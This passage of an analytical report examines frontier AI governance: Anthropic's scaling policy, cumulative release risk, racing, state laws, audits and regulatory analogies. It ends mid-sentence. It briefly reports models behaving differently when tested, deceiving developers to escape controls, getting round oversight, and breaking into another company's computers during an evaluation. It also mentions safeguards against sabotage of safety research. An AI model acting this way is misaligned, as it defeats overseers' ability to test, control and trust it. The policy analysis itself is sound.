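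On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this in an update that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant yet. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. The current edition appears to be version 3.4, in force since July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

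Anthropic (2026) also justified the rewrite by saying that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that some of the safeguards the old policy implied might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report which found that nobody can currently secure model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers.

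The remaining pause commitment depends on the competition. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
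| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has such a model and weak protections | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases it hasn't listed |

A race becomes dangerous when a competitor has weak protections, and Anthropic has promised the least for that case. It did show some restraint voluntarily in November, when it delayed training its next model by six weeks.

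Anthropic has made arguments from marginal risk harder to use than OpenAI has. Approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is normally enough for a Risk Report, but if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

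These Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models, so Anthropic can use them to assess a series of releases as a whole. Several models can come out between two reports, though. Anthropic promises a separate analysis of any model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but a run of modest upgrades might never meet that condition.

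### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described this problem in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from zero to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. Each week he may stay where he is or go up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never go back down. One more step always seems worth taking, since it brings a lot of money and no noticeable increase in pain. If he takes every step, he ends up with $10 million and in such agony that he would gladly give up all the money to return to zero.

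The man goes wrong by comparing each setting only with the one before, much as a reviewer does with a moving baseline. Comparing it with zero would show him how far he has come, but not exactly where to stop, because one more step never makes a difference he can feel. Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. When the man gets there he will want to take another step, but if his plan was reasonable and he foresaw the later facts, including this wish, he should still stop there.

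On Quinn's account, then, a policy of taking every attractive step can be indefensible even when the man can defend each step by comparison with the last. A plan can also justify refusing a step even if nothing about the step itself does. An AI company in the man's position might be right to withhold a model that is barely more dangerous than the last one it released.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied to Quinn that the steps can't all be harmless if together they lead to agony, so each must do the man some harm on average, even if he can't detect it. Their reply fits the case-by-case view, since a reviewer who correctly judged the harm of every step would stop in time. But the reviewer would have to measure differences that the available tests can't detect.

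Anthropic's experience with biological weapons shows how hard that is. By February 2026 its models were passing most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and it notes that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which is presumably what Quinn would advise for someone who can't tell where the line is.

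Quinn's standard also applies to the February rewrite. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tying oneself to the mast is close to what Quinn recommends. Competition was a weak reason to give up the plan early, because Anthropic had foreseen that rivals might go ahead without safeguards and, by its own account, they hadn't yet done so in the way it feared. A better reason was that Anthropic had discovered that its thresholds were hard to read and that some safeguards were beyond any single company. A plan made on mistaken assumptions isn't binding, but it may need to be replaced by a better plan rather than a looser one.

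### Frick's decomposition test

Johann Frick considers the opposite failure, in which the whole looks justified but one of its parts does not. His "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) defends a form of contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible only if it is justifiable to each person it affects. In Frick's version, whether an act is justifiable to someone depends on that person's prospects when the agent acts. A vaccine that will save a million children from certain death but kill one in a thousand of them may be justifiable to every child, because it greatly improves each child's chance of survival.

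This seems to permit too much. A society could pick a few people by lottery and perform fatal experiments on them, and the resulting cures could raise everyone's life expectancy, even allowing for the chance of being picked. Few people would accept this policy, even though it improves everyone's prospects. Frick's decomposition test divides such a policy into its separate actions and requires that the agent be able to justify each one, at the time of acting, to every person affected. Holding the lottery might pass. The experiments fail, because by then the experimenters know who will die, and those people gain nothing from them. The vaccine passes because nobody has to do anything further to the children it will kill.

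Suppose a company's release programme improves everyone's prospects, but just before one release the company learns that the new model can disable a type of pump that only one town's waterworks still uses. The town's residents can object to that release, and the company can't answer them by pointing to the programme's overall benefits. The case-by-case view is right about this, and a regulator who watched only the total risk would miss the residents' complaint.

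The decomposition test isn't enough to justify the twenty releases at 1%, however. Each release might be justifiable to everyone when the company makes it, yet the series would still carry an 18% chance of disaster. Frick's theory also requires the policy as a whole to be justifiable, and the decomposition test is an additional requirement. A sound series therefore needs approval at both levels, because Quinn's steps can each pass even though the policy fails, and Frick's policy can pass despite containing a step that fails.

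### When every company's regime is reasonable

Judging institutions one by one can miss their combined risk, just as judging releases one by one can. This weakens the argument for the institutional view that a board or regulator can watch a series in a way that a release review can't. Five AI companies might each have an independent board, outside auditors and a rule that limits the company's own chance of causing a grave harm to 1% a year. Assessors might approve every one of these regimes. But if each company were at its limit and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one grave harm would be about 5% a year and 40% over a decade, and none of the boards would have decided to accept that.

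Competition can make it worse even if every company cares about safety. In an invented example, companies A and B each believe that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it wins the race itself and 8% if the other does. Cutting its tests short puts a company ahead unless the other does the same, and each company that cuts them adds one percentage point of risk. If neither or both cut their tests, each has an even chance of winning. A would estimate the total risk like this:

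| | B tests fully | B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 6.5% | 9% |
| **A cuts its tests** | 6% | 8.5% |

A thinks that cutting its own tests lowers the risk by half a percentage point, whatever B does. B reasons the same way. So both cut their tests and the risk ends up at 8.5%, although both believe it would have stayed at 6.5% if they had both tested fully. Neither board has been greedy or careless. An assessor who examined either company alone would find a sincere argument that cutting the tests reduced the danger.

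Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026. The company thought that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had. It admitted that verification would be difficult, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI said in the same week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Neither company claimed that its own governance could solve the problem.

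Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

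thezvi considers that concession serious because, if the industry's best practices are still inadequate, spreading them doesn't make up for speeding everyone up. He also wants Amodei, who thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, to say whether he would favour one that included every relevant party. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to pausing at all or only to pausing alone, which a single company's policies can't reveal.

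An assessment of institutions is therefore incomplete if it covers only each company's charter and safety policy. It also has to cover what companies can learn about each other's safeguards, whether they can verify a joint slowdown, and whether anyone can impose one. The same questions arise between countries, since one of Amodei's reasons against a pause is the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead. Even a government that could block dangerous models would repeat the reviewers' mistake if it compared each model only with the latest one on the market.

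Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate policy question from the safeguards on particular models. Pace is a property of the whole series, so reviewers can find every model safe without assessing whether the models are arriving too quickly.

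### Could one reviewer count everything?

Defenders of the case-by-case view reply that all these examples involve bad assessments of single releases. A proper assessment would count the precedent a release sets, the risk that has already built up, and how rivals will react. Suppose a release carries a 1% risk and has a 50% chance of leading each of four rivals to release a model earlier, which would add 0.5% each time. The rivals' reactions add another 1%, so the reviewer should count the release's risk as 2%. On this view, the twentieth release is wrong if the first nineteen have already used up the risk people can fairly be asked to bear.

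This reply succeeds as a defence of the standard, because a reviewer who judges a decision by its effects can include later effects as well as immediate ones. A company could also do much of what the reply requires. Its reviewers could keep a running total, compare each model with the risk at a fixed date as well as with today's, and record how they expect competitors to respond, then check those forecasts at the next release.

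A reviewer inside one company would still lack much of the information needed to judge the series. Rivals' test results and launch dates are mostly secret, and competition law may restrict what companies can tell one another about unreleased products. A reviewer who underestimates the risk of each release by 0.1 percentage points would also underestimate the combined risk of twenty releases by about two points. Testing may not reveal such a small error, because even 3,000 simulated attacks without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and no simulation includes everything a real attacker might do.

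The reviewer would also have to know how much risk this company may use. If a society decided to tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe over ten years, and expected 50 major releases in that time, an equal division would allow each release about 0.1%. But the company with the most useful model might claim more, a newcomer might ask for a share that the established companies have already used, and the people who bear the danger might want to save some of the allowance for a model that cures a disease. Studying a single model can't settle those claims. A defender of the case-by-case view can call the allocation one more decision and judge it by its effects, but that decision sets a rule for everyone, and a company that made it alone would also be deciding how much risk its rivals may impose.

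## Which level laws and auditors can check

A regulator that divided a risk allowance among AI companies would still have to check whether each company stayed within its share. Whichever level matters more in principle, outsiders can act only on what they can verify. They can examine a company's records, staff and procedures, or test one of its models, and each method reveals things the other misses.

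A statute has to define what it applies to, so lawmakers face this choice early. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Entity-based regulation covers a company because of what it is or how much it spends.

### Why counting computation fails

A law's trigger is the condition that brings someone under it. For AI laws, this has usually been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a common threshold of 10²⁶. Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that a company can estimate this number before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply, and that a regulator can verify it. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only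 a proxy for risk.

The link between training compute and capability weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1 does better when it uses more computation to think about a question, which the total for training doesn't include. The smaller o1-mini could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

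Regulators would also have to decide what compute to count toward the threshold. Companies restart failed training runs, and they use one model to write training data for another. If a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, its successor may need so little compute that it falls below the threshold. Two states could settle these questions differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just under it.

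A law could instead apply to companies whose models have dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and that a company could stay outside the law by not looking for them. That would be a serious defect, since they think the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Accountants would still argue about, for example, how much of a shared data centre counts as AI research. But Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so few would be close enough to the threshold for those arguments to matter.

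### Risks that no single model carries

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that a law confined to models would focus on the wrong things. Testing a company's models would not reveal that a spy had stolen an algorithm that lets a hostile government build powerful models of its own. Nor would it reveal that a badly vetted employee had sabotaged the company's safety systems, or that executives had quietly abolished the committee that was supposed to guard against theft and sabotage.

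Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have a highly capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own review, but an employee who connected them could create a danger that neither review covered. A similar problem arises when hundreds of small models work in parallel but reviewers have tested only one.

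Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules about models, but as part of supervising the company. A large developer might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to substantially increase capability or add a substantial risk of severe harm. Lawyers would then not have to argue about whether an altered model counts as a new one.

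The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows both the appeal and a limit of this idea. It changed an existing model, so a law that covered only new models could have missed it. But OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, and might not have thought it worth reporting between the regular disclosures.

Someone who thinks that only the effects of releases matter can accept entity-based regulation without changing their view of justice. If a careless company is easier to identify than a dangerous model, inspecting the company may be the best way to prevent bad releases.

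### The small firm with a dangerous model

A company might try to escape a spending trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. With so few companies at the frontier, any attempt would also be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with firms that really are small. Suppose a firm with 30 employees spends $20 million adapting an openly published model until it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The firm would be far below the $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread this widely, though they think the largest developers would still need their own rules. Governments could restrict who may possess or use such models, but that would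 threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

A trigger based on models can reach some of these firms. According to Bullock and colleagues, the final version of SB 1047 would have covered an adapted version of a covered model if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible, because it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk but also lets the European Commission designate an equally capable model that used less compute. The Commission could therefore designate the small firm's model if someone noticed how dangerous it was.

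New York's RAISE Act (final text in New York State Senate, 2026) combines the two approaches but leaves a different gap. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on such a model but sold almost nothing would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test but avoid the Act's main duties. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

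ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an American advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, would close that gap by using spending instead of revenue as a threshold. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if they had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would still not cover the 30-person firm. To reach that firm, a regulator would need the power to add a developer whose model turned out to be clearly dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a trigger might be reasonable if legislators drafted it cautiously.

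### What the statutes require

Most of these laws impose duties at both levels, but they differ in whether anybody may forbid a particular release.

| Law | Duties concerning the company | Duties concerning each model |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** (vetoed in 2024) | Submit a safety plan | Take "reasonable care" to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage |
| **California SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | "Write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | Publish a report on each new model when deploying it |
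| **New York RAISE Act, as first passed** (June 2025) | Adopt a safety protocol and review it every year | Don't deploy a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
| **New York RAISE Act, as amended** (in force from January 2027) | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Publish a summary of the risk assessments before or when deploying the model |
| **Illinois SB 315** (in force from January 2027, framework and audit duties from January 2028) | Publish a framework, update it every year, and have an independent auditor check compliance | Publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model |
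| **EU Code of Practice** (voluntary, for complying with the AI Act) | Maintain a safety and security framework | Make a "systemic risk acceptance determination" |

New York dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes it as part of the bill that legislators first passed. The governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and in March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced the original article with one that has no such ban. The new article requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, but lets the developer choose its own thresholds.

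To enforce the original ban, New York would have had to persuade a court that a release was unreasonably risky, perhaps before anyone had been hurt, and the company would have held most of the evidence. Under the final version, the attorney general can compare what a company published with what it did. A mismatch is much easier to prove, but the state can no longer object to the release itself, and a company that writes a lax framework and follows it has complied.

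California legislators made a similar trade in late amendments to SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved companies' risk assessments for internal models out of public view, with summaries going to a state office in confidence. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law doesn't require audits.

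New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. A large company may worry more about the publicity than the fine. A patient harmed by a violation can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties in court.

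The European code comes closest to requiring a judgement at both levels. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code. Under the framework, the company sorts a model's capabilities into tiers and estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further protections. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding, so that a later reviewer can check for them.

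However, OpenAI decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and some of its categories are unfinished. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. A regulator could easily confirm that OpenAI had made this decision for a given model, but would need to test the model, or use somebody else's tests, to check whether the decision was right.

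### What an auditor can verify

The idea of auditing AI at several levels predates these laws. In "Auditing large language models" (2023), Jakob Mökander and three co-authors proposed separate audits of the company that builds a model, the model before its release, and the applications that others build on it. A hospital's triage tool can be unsafe even if the model it uses is sound, so passing one audit doesn't make the others unnecessary.

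Illinois has started with checks at the company level. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the duties on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers. The firm expects the three states' similar laws to work as a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

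ARI distinguishes compliance, meaning whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough. A company might promise to add safeguards once a model succeeds in 80% of simulated attacks on a hospital. An auditor who confirms that the last model scored 70% has established compliance, but hasn't shown that 80% was a sensible threshold. ARI would let accredited private firms help check compliance once enough competent ones exist. It would leave judgements about adequacy to the government, because those judgements determine what the next rules require.

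Even to check compliance, auditors need evidence about both the model and the company. ARI points out that testing a model can show that it crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while examining the company can show that a required test never took place.

| What an outsider wants to know | Examining the company | Testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff run the tests that the framework requires? | Yes, if the records are honest | No |
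| Can users get past the model's refusals? | Only whether staff looked into it | Yes, for the attacks that testers try |
| Are the weights safe from theft? | Largely, with access to systems and staff | No |
| Does the model behave the same way when nobody is testing it? | Partly, from monitoring records | Not reliably |
| Are the thresholds strict enough? | Not from compliance records alone | Results help, but can't settle how much risk is acceptable |

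Company records are especially useful for finding repeated failures. Suppose a company makes 200 changes to its models in a year and skips a required test for 20 of them. An auditor who picks 30 changes at random and checks the paperwork has about a 97% chance of finding at least one omission. Testing the four models that the company released that year might not reveal any of the omissions. But if staff ran every required test and the tests were poor, the auditor could find 30 complete files and still miss the danger.

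The auditor also needs to be independent. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, a lenient firm may win more business than a strict one. Under ARI's plan, the government would conduct every examination itself at first. Later, each developer would choose one accredited firm for each type of risk, and the government would eventually assign a second. The regulator would have a reason to investigate a chosen firm that kept finding fewer problems than the assigned one.

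### Evaluators inside the company

Companies release several models a year, so an annual audit leaves long gaps. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, can observe more of what happens between audits. They might see whether managers respond to a worrying test result by delaying the launch or by asking for a different test, while readers of the published report would see only the final number.

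The agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups are an early trial of this. Apollo's small team is at OpenAI for only four months, so it has to choose what to examine. OpenAI isn't obliged to invite it back.

ARI would give a similar job to government examiners, modelled on the teams that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, keeps at the largest banks. A company couldn't end the examiners' access by letting a contract expire. Developers would also have to tell the government every quarter how far they had automated their own research, and report major changes within four business days. The examiners could compare those reports with what they saw.

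Permanent examiners could still grow too friendly with the people they supervise, and they would depend on the same staff to explain unfamiliar technology. Working near a model's developers also doesn't let them see inside the model. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, the results may mislead the examiners along with everyone else. Being inside the company helps examiners most in finding out how staff responded to the evidence they had.

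### Dangers that arise before a release

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a review of release decisions alone would not have covered it. This is strong evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that some dangers come from how a company handles its models, not only from what it sells.

The American statutes do cover some of this. New York's final text defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing or using a model, as well as deploying it. Large developers must explain how they manage the danger of a model getting round their oversight during internal use. They must also send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

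The duty to report incidents is narrower. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's computers during an evaluation and caused millions of dollars in damage, lawyers could still argue over whether the developer had to report it.

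Some officials responded to the July incident by invoking older laws. In a letter of August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, among others. They asked the company to stop certain internal hacking evaluations until it showed it could run them safely. They also told it to preserve its records of earlier incidents, safety policies and staff warnings. Their allegations were based on public reporting. None of the signatories came from California, New York or Illinois, the states with laws written for frontier developers.

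The records they wanted preserved are mostly evidence about the organisation. Tests could show the models' capabilities, but not whether anybody at OpenAI had warned that the testing environment was insecure, or how managers responded.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had classed as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

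OpenAI said it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

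Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, somebody still had to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for such autonomy. It relied on tests of related abilities and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show this, because an earlier and weaker model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

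The complaint therefore combined questions at both levels. An examiner with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether the advisory group had adopted the narrow reading before the launch or only after somebody noticed the problem. A model evaluator could test how long GPT-5.3-Codex worked without help. Neither could determine how much autonomy was too much if the framework didn't define it, which it could have done in one sentence. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public couldn't tell whether anyone was examining either question.

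Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the document SB 53 requires. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. It lacks the promise to halt development of a critical model, for example, and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practice, and that the older one sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

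Using two documents this way is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in laws that enforce whatever a company writes. If breaking a promise can bring a penalty, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less in the enforceable document. A ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because the company still can't misdescribe its safety practices elsewhere. To stop companies from reducing their legal duties by rewriting their own rules, ARI proposes a federal minimum for every framework, with safety margins that regulators could raise but not lower.

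### Checking the promises to California

Not For Private Gain's review, published in September 2026, also examined the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured. It shows how much outsiders can learn about a company's institutions from public evidence. The reviewers, who include Calvin, work for Encode and another advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, so their judgements warrant some caution. But they explain each judgement and credit OpenAI where they find that it complied.

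| Reviewers' verdict | Number of commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | The company reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The company gives the nonprofit enough staff and resources |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission |

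"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the reviewers saw no sign of a violation but could not confirm compliance. They could establish facts about formal structure, such as who holds which shares, but had much more trouble assessing conduct. For example, the company's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but no one can tell from the charter what actually motivates those decisions. The reviewers marked this commitment as potentially broken because of the year's security incidents. Those incidents are weak evidence at best, since directors who care only about safety can still make bad decisions.

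One doubtful item seems to have been resolved since. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment in September, which can be checked from one public announcement, appears to meet that condition. The reviewers found no comparable evidence that the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own to oversee the company. They also couldn't read the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or find out how OpenAI defines the "safety and security" decisions that right covers.

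The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. An auditor with access to the committee's minutes could have confirmed this quickly. The public learned it only because Musk sued, and still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

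## What drug approval, aircraft certification and content moderation show

Regulators of medicines and aircraft had to choose between examining companies and examining products long before anyone tried to audit an AI developer. Social media platforms faced a similar choice when people began to argue over deleted posts. These comparisons apply only partly to AI, because a frontier model is not much like a pill, an airliner or a post.

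### Approving drugs and inspecting factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges new drugs one at a time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The company tries a new molecule on animals, then on people without the disease to see whether it is toxic, and then on patients to see whether it is safe and works. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company and can refuse the drug at the end.

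The power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich one wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. The FDA has less leverage over a drug it has already approved. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises, though some of the other studies may have needed more time.

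A good drug can still hurt people if the factory makes it badly, and testing the finished tablets won't reliably reveal the problem. If one tablet in 1,000 is contaminated, a random sample of 200 will contain no contaminated tablets about 82% of the time. Factory inspectors therefore look at equipment, records and staff. Under American law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the tablets.

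An AI company needs inspecting because its models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and because thieves could steal the weights. Carpenter and Ezell note that an unapproved drug sitting on a shelf poses little risk of this kind. Drug makers are also inspected for variation between tablets, which isn't a concern with copies of a model.

They see other problems with approving models as the FDA approves drugs. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. It is unclear which of these changes make it a new product. Doctors also know that many drugs damage the liver, and they can count the cases. Nobody has a list of the ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe or knows how likely each one is.

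AI does meet one condition that favors approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best where a few large companies dominate, because a regulator can keep track of them, and the computing power needed to train a frontier model makes secret development harder. They don't claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law allowed inspection and removal of drugs already on sale, and Congress added review before sale only in 1938, after a poisonous solvent in a liquid medicine had killed about 100 people. Relying on disasters to prompt reform is a bad plan for AI if the first one could be far larger.

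### Certifying the developer

In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program. Medical software changes much faster than a hip implant, but both came under a legal framework from 1976. The FDA said the pilot would vet mainly the developer rather than the product. A company that passed could submit less information before selling new software, and the agency was considering whether some products could be sold without any prior review. More than 100 companies showed interest. The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily, partly for their records of quality.

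The FDA described the results in its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Its staff appraised the companies in person and remotely, looking at how they designed, tested and maintained software, and then tried to use what they had learned in two kinds of test:

- **Looking back.** Reviewers took applications that the agency had already decided and replaced some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Short summaries raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a report detailed enough to study.
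- **Looking forward.** For new applications, the FDA compared its ordinary review with a mock package that combined an appraisal with a shorter product review. Every real application still went through the ordinary process.

Existing law limited the second test. The pilot had nine participants because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more parties. The FDA also confined the trial to De Novo, a route for novel devices, and few products qualified. When the agency accepts a device by that route, it sets rules for a whole category, which any company can later use for a similar device. The FDA therefore could not have limited a lighter review to developers it had appraised. It also could not compel participants to provide anything the law didn't already require.

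The FDA concluded that it needed new legislation to run its Pre-Cert programme as planned. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and who felt vindicated.

The law wasn't the only obstacle. The FDA had begun its appraisals without fixed criteria, so the results were too vague to support decisions. It collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, including complaints, security problems and how often it had to withdraw an update. The FDA learned more from evidence of how a company's processes had worked over time than from its written procedures. This suggests that an AI company's published safety framework is a poor basis for judging the company.

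The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of every moderate-risk device. It considered those reviews especially valuable for risky or novel devices and couldn't yet say which low-risk devices might safely go without them. It still wanted to appraise companies in future, so that product reviews could focus on what it can't learn from an appraisal.

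The FDA's pilot was a poor test of whether good developers make safe products, because few devices went through it and the agency didn't compare patient outcomes. But even though the agency had picked strong companies and wanted the idea to work, it kept product reviews for the cases most like the release of a frontier AI model.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification relies much more on the manufacturer. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate some of its work, and at Boeing a group of the company's own employees checks designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA would otherwise have to hire enough engineers to check every part of every new airliner. In 2012, a joint government and industry report recommended using this delegation programme fully to manage the FAA's workload and keep up with new technology, according to an audit by the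 Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2015).

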